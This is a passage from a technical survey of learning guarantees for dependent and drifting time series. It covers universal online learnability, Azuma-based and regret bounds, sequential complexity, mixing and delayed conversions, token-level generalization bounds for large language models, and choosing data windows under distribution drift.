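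These results are strict because f* can be any function. Simchowitz and colleagues could estimate the coefficient of a random walk with an error of order 1/n because they assumed a linear model. Even Xₜ = t becomes easy if f* must be 0 up to some unknown time and 1 afterwards, because a learner that repeats the last label makes at most one mistake after its first guess. Hanneke and Hongao Wang later studied such restrictions in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2024), which characterizes the processes on which an online learner can succeed for each class of functions with binary labels.

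### Is there one rule for every learnable process?

A learner designed for a particular process is of little use to someone who doesn't know the process. Hanneke therefore looks for a single rule that succeeds for every f* on every process where some rule can, and calls such a rule optimistically universal.

Many standard methods do not achieve this. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is consistent for all i.i.d. inputs. But its inductive version fails on a process Hanneke constructs, even though the process meets his shrinking-sets condition. In this process, each half of the interval from 0 to 1 alternates between quiet and busy periods, with one half busy while the other is quiet. A half receives only points on a fine grid, all labelled 0, during its quiet periods, while nearly all its points in busy periods are random and labelled 1. By the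 end of a quiet period, almost every location in that half has a grid point as its nearest neighbour, so the rule predicts 0 there and is wrong about nearly every point of the later busy periods.

When the input space is uncountable, no inductive rule at all is optimistically universal. Hanneke's proof constructs a bad process for any given rule. At first, every k-th input comes from one half of the space and has label 0, while the others come from the other half and have label 1. There are two possibilities:

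- The rule may keep failing to predict 0 on a substantial part of the first half, however much data it gets. The process then continues in this way forever, with label 0 throughout that half, and the rule keeps making mistakes there.
- The rule may come to predict 0 on a substantial part of the space. In that case, f* is 0 only at the isolated points already drawn with that label, and 1 nearly everywhere else. The process now draws from the whole space for so long that the rule's mistakes dominate its average loss. It then starts again with a larger k.

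The data up to that moment fit both possibilities. The draws' distribution changes, but they are all independent and their long-run frequencies converge, so learning can fail even without dependence or unstable frequencies.

A self-adaptive learner continues to observe unlabelled inputs after the labels stop, and Hanneke constructs a self-adaptive rule that is optimistically universal. The unlabelled inputs don't enlarge the set of learnable processes, but they allow a single rule to learn under every process in that set.

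Hanneke left open whether such a rule exists for online learning and offered $5,000 for an answer. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered both this question and the one about the o(T) condition. He showed that the condition is sufficient in general, and that a slightly modified nearest-neighbour rule learns online on every process that satisfies it.

The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule can fail because a few bad points repeatedly serve as the nearest neighbour and cause a mistake each time. Blanchard's rule deletes a point from memory once it has served as the nearest neighbour twice. Using the k nearest neighbours instead of one doesn't solve the problem if k is fixed or grows more slowly than roughly n/ln n, where n is the sample size.

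All of these results require bounded loss. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) prove in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* that when loss is unbounded, the learnable processes are exactly those that take finitely many different values with probability 1. Memorizing labels is then optimistically universal. If the path keeps reaching new inputs, f* can be chosen so that the loss at each one is large enough to keep the average from converging. Even independent draws from a normal distribution are not learnable, so useful guarantees for unbounded loss require restrictions on f*.

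### Labels that are not a function of the input

Noiseless labels are unrealistic in most forecasting problems, where the input is a window of past values and the label is the next value. *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (Hanneke, 2022) drops this assumption and allows the labels to depend in any way on the inputs, on each other and on the past. The inputs must still meet the shrinking-sets condition.

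A single online rule then has a long-run average loss no higher than that of any fixed function of the input. The rule weights a growing list of functions by their past losses and picks its predictions at random according to those weights. For a stationary series and bounded loss, its long-run average loss is no higher than that of any fixed function of the last q values. Earlier results of this kind required the inputs and labels to be jointly stationary and ergodic, or to obey a law of large numbers.

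The proof gives an explicit bound on the rule's regret relative to the first n^(1/4) functions on the list. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound's main term falls below 1 only after about 40 million observations, when the comparison includes about 80 functions. The result therefore shows that learning is possible but gives no useful guarantee for a series of ordinary length.

These positive results cover all stationary ergodic inputs but don't contradict Nobel's theorem, which rules out a single procedure that recovers the regression function from every ergodic series of pairs. Those series include ones whose errors depend on one another, and such errors can look like part of the function for a long time. Hanneke's results for inductive and self-adaptive learners avoid this problem by assuming noiseless labels. He also allows the inductive learner to be designed for the specific process.

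The later result for online learners allows arbitrary labels, but its goal is to predict well relative to a set of competitors, rather than to estimate the regression function. Suppose the inputs are independent uniform draws and the labels come from a sticky coin with s = 0.9, independent of the inputs. The regression function is then 1/2 everywhere. An online learner that repeats the last label doesn't estimate this function, but it is wrong only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for any competitor that is a fixed classifier using only the input.

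### Why no test can settle the matter

Hanneke also proves that if the input space is infinite, no consistent test can determine whether a process allows learning, in any of the three settings. A consistent test gives the right answer with probability tending to 1 as the series grows.

No test can consistently determine whether a process is learnable, as a construction with deterministic inputs shows. The inputs first repeat one value. If this continued forever, the process would be learnable, so a consistent test must eventually report "learnable" with high probability. Once it does, the inputs switch to a new value at every step. If this continued forever, the process would be unlearnable, so the test must eventually report "unlearnable". The inputs then return to the first value until the answer changes again, and the two phases keep alternating. The resulting process is either learnable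 or not, but the test keeps changing its answer, so its user has to assume learnability.

Stationarity removes the problem when labels are noiseless and loss is bounded, because every stationary process is then learnable in all three settings. It also makes other properties testable. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* gives a test that, with probability 1, eventually determines whether a stationary ergodic series is i.i.d., a result Morvai and Weiss proved first. But the test does not show how long a series must be before the answer is reliable.

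## What can be guaranteed without assuming anything about the process?

No finite series can confirm stationarity or mixing, but one guarantee holds under any dependence or drift. Although it uses the full sample size n, it covers only the average conditional risk over the steps the learner has already completed.

### Azuma's inequality

At each time t, a learner picks a predictor hₜ using only Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁. It then sees Zₜ and incurs the loss ℓ(hₜ, Zₜ), which lies between 0 and 1. Let rₜ be the conditional risk of hₜ, its expected loss on Zₜ given the past, and let Dₜ = rₜ − ℓ(hₜ, Zₜ). Given the past, Dₜ has mean zero and lies between rₜ − 1 and rₜ, an interval of length 1.

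Azuma's inequality covers any D₁, …, Dₙ that have mean zero given the past and, given the past, lie in intervals of lengths c₁, …, cₙ. For every s > 0,

P(Σ Dₜ ≥ s) ≤ exp(−2s² / Σ cₜ²).

Where Hoeffding's proof relies on independence, Azuma's removes one term of the sum at a time. Given the first n − 1 observations, only Dₙ is still random, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the conditional expectation of exp(λDₙ) by exp(λ²/8) when cₙ = 1. Repeating the step for Dₙ₋₁ and so on back to D₁ bounds the expectation of exp(λΣDₜ) by exp(nλ²/8). Markov's inequality with λ = 4ε then gives P(ΣDₜ ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−2nε²). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

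(1/n) Σ rₜ ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(hₜ, Zₜ) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.039 for every process, including the copied coin. With the coin, the rule "always predict 1" has a conditional risk of 1/2 at the first step. After that, its conditional risk equals its observed loss, so the averages of the two differ by only 0.0005, even though the series has an effective sample size of 1 for estimating the coin's mean.

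The same example shows why the bound does not constrain population risk. On a path of all ones, always predicting 1 has an average conditional risk of 0.0005 but a population risk of 0.5.

The bound does not cover times after the data end either. If a process produces 0 a thousand times and 1 from then on, the rule "always predict 0" makes no errors on the first thousand steps and is wrong at every later step.

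The guarantee also does not cover a single final predictor. A predictor fitted to all n observations is chosen after seeing them, so its Dₜ need not have mean zero. The last predictor in the sequence h₁, …, hₙ could also have a very high risk, since it contributes only 1/n of the average. For independent data and convex loss, averaging the n predictors gives a predictor whose population risk is no higher than their average risk. This fails for conditional risk in general, because each rₜ refers to a different distribution.

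### Regret

The average observed loss in the bound may itself be high. Regret compares it with the best fixed predictor in hindsight:

Regretₙ = Σ ℓ(hₜ, Zₜ) − min over h in H of Σ ℓ(h, Zₜ).

Some learners have low regret on every possible sequence. At each step, the exponentially weighted average algorithm draws one predictor, with probability proportional to exp(−η × the predictor's total past loss), and uses its prediction. With N predictors, n steps and η = √(8 ln N / n), the algorithm's expected regret is at most √(n ln N / 2) on any sequence. For 1,000 predictors and 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.059 per step.

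By Azuma's inequality, the learner's average conditional risk is close to its average observed loss, which is at most Regretₙ/n above that of the best fixed predictor. A second application, with a union bound over the N predictors, relates their observed losses to their conditional risks. In the example, the three steps add 0.043, 0.059 and 0.073 to the bound, so with 95% confidence the learner's average conditional risk is within 0.17 of the lowest that any of the 1,000 predictors achieves on the path. For independent data, the uniform bound for the same class puts the excess population risk of empirical risk minimization below 0.15.

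But the best fixed predictor may be poor. Suppose the label is 0 for 500 steps and 1 for the next 500, and the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Each is wrong half the time, so a learner that guesses at random has an expected regret of zero, while one that repeats the last label makes at most two mistakes. Exponential weights also adapts slowly. After the 500 ones, the two predictors have equal total losses, so the algorithm still predicts 0 with probability 1/2. If the label is instead 0 for 600 steps and 1 for 400, the algorithm almost certainly predicts 0 at the end.

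Agarwal and Duchi acknowledge in *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (2011) that a fixed comparator is sometimes unnatural, and they cite work on comparators that change slowly.

### Infinite classes

A union bound over predictors no longer works when the class is infinite, and the ordinary Rademacher complexity can't replace it. The standard proof for i.i.d. data introduces a second independent sample and swaps each Zₜ with its counterpart with probability 1/2, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In a dependent series, a swap at time t changes the distribution of the later observations.

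Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, developed a version that allows for this. It places the examples on a binary tree, so that the example at level t depends on the earlier random signs:

ℜₙ^seq(F) = sup over trees z of E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σₜ f(zₜ(σ₁, …, σₜ₋₁)) ].

If each level of the tree has the same example at every node, the signs don't affect the examples. The expression is then the ordinary complexity for a fixed list, apart from the factor of 2 and the absolute value in the earlier definition. For every process, the largest difference over F between average conditional risk and average observed loss is at most 2ℜₙ^seq(F) in expectation.

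Threshold classifiers, which predict 1 when x > θ and 0 otherwise, show how much the tree matters. Their VC dimension is 1, so they are easy to learn from independent data. But suppose every label is an independent fair coin flip, and each input is the midpoint of an interval that starts as [0, 1] and shrinks to its left half after a 1 and its right half after a 0. The labels 1, 0 then give the inputs 1/2, 1/4, 3/8. Some threshold always fits all n labels perfectly, yet every threshold has a conditional risk of 1/2 at every step, so the gap between empirical and conditional risk for the fitted threshold stays at 1/2 however long the series is.

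The Littlestone dimension measures this kind of richness. It is defined using trees in which the label of each input determines which of two inputs comes next. The dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which, for every path, some predictor in the class gives exactly the labels along that path. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, but real data have finite precision. If inputs can take only 1,023 values, the dimension of thresholds is 10.

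For a class with Littlestone dimension L, the sequential complexity is of order √(L/n), a rate credited to *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021). According to *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021), the best achievable worst-case regret per step for 0–1 or absolute loss is within a factor of 2 of the sequential complexity.

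### One predictor, judged on the path it came from

*On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (Dawid and Tewari, 2022) uses this complexity to bound the excess risk of a single final predictor, which is its average conditional risk over the n steps already observed minus the lowest such risk in the class. For empirical risk minimization, the expected excess is at most 4ℜₙ^seq(F) for every process.

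In binary classification, they prove that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is also the condition for online learning with worst-case data. If the dimension is infinite, then for every learner and every n, some process makes the expected excess at least about 1/8. Hanneke instead restricts the process and allows any target function.

The same classes are learnable in both settings, but empirical risk minimization works only in Dawid and Tewari's. With the same two constant predictors, labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and ties going to "always 1", an online learner that follows the predictor with the fewest errors so far is wrong every time. The same rule is optimal when judged in retrospect on the whole path, because conditional risk equals observed loss on a deterministic sequence. The example also shows that the guarantee can be of little use for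 predicting the next observation.

The retrospective target is more useful when part of the process is random but fixed for good. In one of Dawid and Tewari's examples,

Yₜ = f*(Xₜ) + ξₜ + ξ₀,

where the inputs are independent, the ξ's are independent standard normal variables and the class allows adding any constant to a function. The shared shock ξ₀ never fades, so the series does not mix. Least squares converges to f* + ξ₀ instead of f*, and for this path that is the better predictor.

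### From the path to population risk

Bounding population risk again requires the process to mix. Agarwal and Duchi evaluate the predictor wₜ on an observation τ steps later, Zₜ₊τ. Under mixing, this observation is almost independent of the data used to choose wₜ, so the loss of wₜ on Zₜ₊τ is a nearly unbiased estimate of its population risk. Regret, however, involves the loss of wₜ₊τ on Zₜ₊τ. The two losses are close only if the learner is stable, meaning that its weights change by at most a small amount κₜ at step t.

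If the loss changes by at most G per unit of weight and never exceeds B, the average excess population risk of w₁, …, wₙ is at most

Regretₙ/n + Gτ × (average of κₜ) + 2τB/n + a random term,

where mixing keeps the expected value of the random term small. The loss must be convex, so that the average of the n weight vectors inherits the bound. Under geometric mixing, the excess risk is of order (ln n)/√n, or (ln n)/n if the loss is also strongly convex.

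Low regret is not enough without stability, as the sticky coin with values +1 and −1 shows at s = 0.9. Suppose the loss is −wX + 0.1|w| for weights between −1 and 1, and the learner sets w to the last value. Its average loss is about −0.8, far below that of any fixed weight, so its regret is far below zero. But each of its weights has a population risk of 0.1, while w = 0 has a risk of 0. The learner's low loss comes from predicting the next value, which it cannot do on a fresh draw. The learner is unstable because its weight jumps between −1 and 1 about once every 20 steps.

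Agarwal and Duchi also bound the risk after the data end. Over the next m steps of the same path, the average conditional excess risk is at most the population excess risk plus

Bφ(τ) + B(τ − 1)/m,

for any τ, where their φ is twice the largest distance between the distribution τ steps ahead and the stationary one. The proof gives up on the first τ − 1 steps and relies on mixing for the rest. For the sticky coin with B = 1 and m = 1,000, the best choice is τ = 44, which adds 0.053. For m = 1 the bound is useless, so it does not address the very next observation.

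### Delaying the feedback

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, replace stability with a delay. They prove PAC-Bayes bounds. The learning algorithm outputs a probability distribution Q over predictors, and the bound grows as Q gets further from a distribution P₁ fixed before seeing the data.

The proof invents a game in which a second, online learner picks a distribution Pₜ over predictors at each step. The cost of predictor h is cₜ(h) = ℓ(h, Zₜ) − R(h), its loss minus its population risk. Nobody has to play the game, so it does not matter that R is unknown. Writing ⟨P, c⟩ for the average cost under P, the generalization gap of Q is −(1/n)Σ⟨Q, cₜ⟩. Adding and subtracting the online learner's costs gives

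gap = (1/n) Σ⟨Pₜ − Q, cₜ⟩ − (1/n) Σ⟨Pₜ, cₜ⟩.

The first term is the online learner's regret against Q, divided by n. For i.i.d. data, the second term has mean zero and Azuma's inequality bounds it. For dependent data, the online learner may use only observations at least d steps old. The second term's mean is then at most φ_d, the largest amount by which a predictor's population risk can exceed its expected loss given the past up to d steps earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ,

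gap ≤ (delayed regret)/n + φ_d + √(2d ln(1/δ) / n).

The online learner handles the delay by running d copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, each on n/d of the steps. The regret term then also behaves as if the sample size were n/d. Under geometric mixing, d only needs to grow like ln n.

For 10,000 values of the sticky coin and 1,000 predictors whose losses depend on the current value, the guarantee is looser for population risk than for average conditional risk. Azuma's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that every predictor's average conditional risk is within 0.022 of its average observed loss. For population risk, the delayed bound with a uniform P₁ is 0.34 at the best delay, d = 19. Part of this increase is due to the proof method, since the spectral-gap inequality gives 0.097.

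The delayed bound is better than blocking when mixing is slow. If φ_d falls like 1/d, the delayed bound's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), whereas keeping separated points gives n^(−1/4) at fixed confidence. Blocking multiplies the mixing coefficient by the number of blocks, while φ_d enters the delayed bound only once.

The condition of Abélès and colleagues, which they describe as weaker than β-mixing, is weaker in one respect and stronger in another. It measures only how the past shifts expected losses, so dependence that barely affects the losses hardly counts. But it must hold for every past, which φ-mixing guarantees and β-mixing does not. The Gaussian AR(1) series, which is β-mixing but not φ-mixing, can therefore violate the condition.

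In *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024), Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi developed a similar method at the same time. Their method uses no delay but requires a stable online learner. Abélès and colleagues note that delays could remove the stability condition from Agarwal and Duchi's results too.

### Counting tokens in language models

A language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Tokens within a document depend strongly on one another, so earlier bounds counted each document as one data point, which leaves few data points. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The document-level bounds beat random guessing only for models so heavily compressed that they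 wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. They apply Azuma's inequality to each possible model h and divide the failure probability among the models according to weights P(h) fixed in advance. A model that compresses to C bits has a weight of roughly 2^(−C). For m tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

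average conditional risk ≤ average observed loss + Δ √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m ).

The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the actual token. Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution keeps this loss within a range Δ.

The table gives the bounds for GPT2 models on 9 billion tokens of web text and for LLaMA2 models, compressed to about two bits per parameter, on 1.2 trillion tokens.

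| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.52 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.14 | 14.97 |

The last LLaMA2 figure comes from the paper's appendix. The main text has 6.39, but the error rates beside it match the appendix's entry for the chat version of the model.

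All the bounds beat random guessing, but within each model family they get worse as the model grows. At two bits per parameter and a loss range of 15 bits, the complexity penalty is about 1 bit per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one. This increase is larger than the reduction in training loss from using the larger model.

These bounds limit the expected loss averaged over the contexts in the data, where each context stays fixed and only the next token is redrawn from its true distribution. As Lotfi and colleagues state, the bounds do not cover new contexts. They still rule out pure memorization of the observed tokens, because many contexts allow several continuations.

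Lotfi and colleagues also argue that the bounded quantity predicts performance on other tasks. Their estimate of it for GPT2 models has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on those tasks. This is weak evidence, because it comes from four model sizes, and any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate well with accuracy. The bound itself gets worse as models grow, while accuracy mostly improves.

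### Using the variance of the loss

Finzi and colleagues bound the same kind of risk with a sharper inequality. It resembles Freedman's inequality, which extends Bernstein's to martingales, but uses a measure of variance that can be computed from the data. For a model with N parameters stored at b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, let C ≈ (N/D) b ln 2. The conditional risk of a smoothed, compressed version of the model then exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

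C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss added by compression),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The complexity C enters the first term directly, whereas Azuma's inequality gives √(C/2) ln V.

Finzi and colleagues assume about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With b = 3 and V = 50,000, C is about 1/9 and the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. By itself, the corresponding term from Azuma's inequality would be 2.6 nats.

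They computed the bound for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, except the largest, which did not compress properly. At the four bits per parameter they used, the first and third terms add up to about 2 nats at every size, so the bound on the gap improves with scale only through the other two terms, each a fraction of a nat. Their fitted curve for Σ implies that the second term falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion.

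A second calculation estimates a model's information content from its training curve instead of its parameter count. With this estimate, C itself shrinks with scale, but the bounds are looser for the Pythia models. The calculation also subtracts an estimate of the data's remaining information, where a strict guarantee would need a lower bound, so its result is less secure than the parameter-based one.

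### New text

A guarantee for new text has to deal with new contexts, and the full token count no longer applies. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, study N independent sequences of T tokens from a Markov process with finite memory. Their bound on the expected gap for new sequences contains

√(τ_min I / 2NT),

where I is the mutual information between the training data and the learned model. The factor τ_min is the one from Paulin's coupling bound with grouped observations, so 10,000 values of the sticky coin again count as about 170.

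The square root is also multiplied by a factor that grows with context length, because each token affects the prediction for every context that contains it. For a context of 1,024 tokens, this factor exceeds 4,000. A refined version removes this factor but uses the mixing time of whole context windows, which cannot be shorter than the window.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) also bounds the risk on new documents, but assumes that documents are independent and come from a specific model of text. In this model, each document combines language patterns shared by all documents with its own hidden context. More training documents help a transformer learn the shared patterns, but it has to infer the hidden context of a new document from that document alone.

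## Do the guarantees survive a changing distribution?

Azuma's inequality holds under any drift, but only for steps the learner has already completed. A guarantee for the next step needs some link between that step and the past, which stationarity provides. Without stationarity, the possible guarantees depend largely on whether the change is in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and outputs.

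### Changing inputs and changing relations

A random walk's distribution keeps changing, but least squares still estimates its coefficient with an error of order 1/n because the same coefficient links every value to the next. An old observation is therefore as useful for estimating the coefficient as a recent one of the same size.

Suppose instead that the inputs keep the same distribution, but Yₜ = θₜXₜ + Wₜ, with θₜ = 1 in the first half of the series and θₜ = 2 in the second. Least squares on the whole series converges to 1.5. More data make the estimate more precise, but it stays 0.5 below 2, the coefficient for the next observation.

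A change in the inputs alone is harmless only if the predictor class contains the true relation. Suppose Y = X² and the learner fits Y = wX. When the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best w is 0.75, with a mean squared error of 0.0125. If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, the best w becomes 1.61. The old weight then has an error of 1.89, compared with 0.17 for the new one, although the relation between X and Y never changed. The training inputs must also vary in every direction that matters later. If one input was always zero during training, its coefficient can't be estimated, however much training data there is.

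### Discrepancy

Let Rₜ(h) be the expected loss of predictor h on a fresh draw from the distribution at time t. The discrepancy between a training step t and the next step n + 1 is

disc(t, n + 1) = sup over h in H of |Rₜ(h) − Rₙ₊₁(h)|.

The measure comes from domain adaptation, the study of training on one distribution and predicting on another. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2016), in *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes*, add it to the blocking bound. With 2μ blocks of length a and losses between 0 and M, their argument shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

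Rₙ₊₁(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ℜ_μ(F) + D + M √(ln(2/δ′) / 2μ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The new term D is the average discrepancy between the training steps and step n + 1, taken over either the odd or the even blocks, whichever gives the larger average. The other terms have the same meaning as in the bound for stationary series, except that the examples in the complexity term may now follow different distributions.

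The published version has 8μ instead of 2μ in the last term, which halves it. The proof divides a block's influence by n, although each half of the series contains only n/2 observations. For a single predictor with independent fair-coin losses and δ = 0.001, the published bound fails about 0.3% of the time instead of 0.1%.

D is zero for a stationary process. It is also zero for squared loss and linear functions of the last q values whenever the mean and the autocovariances stay constant, even if other features of the distribution change. A Markov chain that starts away from its stationary distribution has a small D because the effect of its starting point soon fades. For a sticky coin with s = 0.9 and a known first value, the average discrepancy over 1,000 steps is at most 0.005.

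Mixing alone does not keep D small. Independent normal variables with mean t at time t have mixing coefficients of zero, but their distribution moves further from its starting point at every step.

Kuznetsov and Mohri also bound conditional risk, using φ-mixing. In their worked case, the forecast must be made about ln n steps ahead. Conditional and average risk s steps ahead differ by at most Mφ(s), so at that horizon the observed past has little effect on the risk.

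They describe mixing as necessary for learning with average risk, but their theorem shows only that every algorithm fails on some stationary process without mixing. Like the copied coin, the process they construct repeats one of two labelled examples forever, so the learner never sees the other label. Other processes without mixing, such as the alternating series, are easy to learn.

The observed series alone cannot bound D. Suppose the first n labels are all 0. The next label may be 0 or 1, and the training data are the same in both cases, so any learner has an expected error of at least 1/2 in one of them. If the next label is 1, the risk of the predictor "always 0" rises from 0 to 1, so D = 1 however large n is.

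### A bound without mixing

In 2015, Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-stationary Time Series*, dropped the mixing assumption and bounded the conditional risk of the very next observation. The learner gives each training loss a weight qₜ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

E[ℓ(h, Zₙ₊₁) | past] ≤ Σ qₜ ℓ(h, Zₜ) + disc(q) + 2α + M √(Σ qₜ²) √(2 ln(N/δ)).

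N is the expected number of functions needed to approximate the class to accuracy α on sequences that the process can generate. It can be far smaller than the worst-case number. For threshold classifiers on a two-state chain, N is 2, while the worst-case number grows exponentially with n. With equal weights, √(Σ qₜ²) is 1/√n, so dependence does not change this term.

The dependence moves into the discrepancy, which now compares conditional risks:

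disc(q) = sup over h of ( E[ℓ(h, Zₙ₊₁) | past] − Σ qₜ E[ℓ(h, Zₜ) | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁] ).

The quantity disc(q) can be large even for a stationary process. After the sticky coin shows a 1, the rule "always predict 0" has a conditional risk of 0.95 at the next step but only about 0.5 on average over a long path. With equal weights, disc(q) is therefore about 0.45, because the supremum includes this rule even though no sensible learner would choose it.

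To estimate disc(q), Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that the last s steps resemble the next one. Let p be equal weights on those s steps. The discrepancy then splits into two parts. The difference between the last s steps and step n + 1 is small by assumption. The difference between the last s steps and the weighted past can be estimated from observed losses, as

sup over h of Σ (pₜ − qₜ) ℓ(h, Zₜ).

The estimation error is proportional to √(Σ (pₜ − qₜ)²), which is close to 1/√s when the weights qₜ are spread evenly over a long series.

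This penalty cancels any guaranteed benefit from older data. For every h, the weighted loss plus the estimated difference is at least the average loss over the last s steps. The two square-root terms also sum to at least 1/√s, by the triangle inequality. So for a fixed N, no choice of weights gives a smaller bound than using the last s observations alone. Weighting may still reduce the actual error. Kuznetsov and Mohri use the bound to design forecasting algorithms that choose weights by convex optimization, but they report only preliminary experiments.

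Hanneke and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, assume β-mixing and require the total change in the distribution over n steps to grow more slowly than n. Their method's average excess risk then tends to zero for bounded classes of real-valued functions whose analogue of the VC dimension is finite. Changes of size 1/√t at step t meet the limit on total change because they add up to about 2√n, but a constant change per step does not, however small.

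### How much of the past to use

Under constant drift, a learner has to discard old data. Suppose the distribution moves by at most Δ per step in total variation distance, so that no predictor's risk changes by more than Δ per step. If the learner uses only the last w observations and they are independent, its error is roughly

1/√w + Δw.

The first term is sampling error, and the second is the most that the risk can have changed across the window. Setting the derivative to zero gives

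w = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3), with an error of (3/2)(2Δ)^(1/3).

For Δ = 0.00001, the best window contains about 1,357 observations and gives an error bound of about 0.041. Neither number depends on the series length n, provided n is at least 1,357. A learner with a million observations should therefore discard more than 99.8% of them. A learner that uses all of its 18,000 observations gets an error bound of 0.19.

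The drift term slightly overestimates the error from drift, since the average observation in the window is about w/2 steps old. Using Δw/2 instead gives a window of 2,154 and an error of 0.032.

For classifiers with VC dimension ν, the sampling error is of order √(ν/w), and the same calculation gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces this line of work through Bartlett (1992) and Barve and Long (1996, 1997). That work led to Long's 1998 proof that an algorithm attains this rate even when the class does not contain the true rule.

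No algorithm can improve on the cube root of Δ in general. Kuznetsov and Mohri credit this lower bound to Barve and Long. A rough calculation shows why it holds. A change of size ε takes at least ε/Δ steps to build up, and with ε/Δ observations an algorithm can detect only differences larger than about √(Δ/ε). It therefore cannot detect the change while ε is below √(Δ/ε), or equivalently below Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.00001, that threshold is about 0.02.

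Drift weakens the guarantee much less when the aim is to monitor predictors rather than to learn a good one. Suppose a learner uses predictor hₜ at step t and records its loss. Azuma's inequality bounds the gap between the average recorded loss and the average risk Rₜ(hₜ). One step later, each predictor's risk has changed by at most Δ. The average recorded loss is therefore within about 1/√n + Δ of the average risk one step ahead, and the drift adds only 0.00001.

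Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, proves a general version with an expected error of order 1/√n + Cₙ/n. Cₙ is a budget for the total movement of the distribution, measured in Fisher–Rao distance, which reflects how easily data can distinguish nearby distributions. It includes movement caused by the learner's own actions, as when recommendations change users' tastes. The result requires a smooth family of distributions, and Zaichyk shows that the rate is the best possible for some such families. But a sudden change may have little effect on an average. If every label flips after the last step, the average one-step-ahead risk rises by only 1/n, although the next prediction is wrong.

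### The effective sample size of weighted data

A learner can also let observations fade gradually instead of cutting them off. If independent observations with variance σ² have weights wₜ, their weighted average has variance σ² Σwₜ² / (Σwₜ)². Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = (Σwₜ)² / Σwₜ².

Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, credit this measure to Leslie Kish, who worked on survey sampling. Equal weights on w observations give n_eff = w. Exponential forgetting gives an observation of age i the weight γⁱ, with γ between 0 and 1. For a long series, the sums are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ²), so

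n_eff = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the effective sample size is 199 and the weighted average age of the data is 99 steps. An equally weighted window of 199 observations has the same average age, so a linear drift biases both means equally.

Serial dependence lowers n_eff further. If the autocorrelations are ρᵏ, observations k steps apart contribute an extra 2(γρ)ᵏ to the variance, relative to the contribution of single observations. Summing over k gives

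n_eff = [(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)] × [(1 − γρ)/(1 + γρ)].

| γ | Average age | n_eff, independent data | n_eff, autocorrelations 0.8ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 199 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1,999 | 223 |

These values are for estimating a mean. As in the unweighted case, dependence need not make the estimate of a regression coefficient less precise if the errors are unpredictable.

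Dependence also lengthens the best window. If it divides the effective sample size by τ, the sampling error becomes √(τ/w), and both the best window and its error grow by a factor of τ^(1/3). With Δ = 0.00001 and τ = 9, the window grows from 1,357 to about 2,823 observations and the error from 0.041 to 0.085. The error only about doubles because drift was already limiting it.

### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

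The formula for the best window requires Δ, which learners rarely know. With one observation from each distribution, they often cannot estimate it either. Mazzetto and Upfal choose a window without Δ by testing whether a longer one would help.

Their algorithm starts with r = 1. At each stage it computes every predictor's average loss over the last r observations and over the last 2r, and finds the largest difference between the two averages across all predictors. If this difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the sampling error of order 1/√r, the algorithm doubles r. Otherwise it stops and uses the last r observations.

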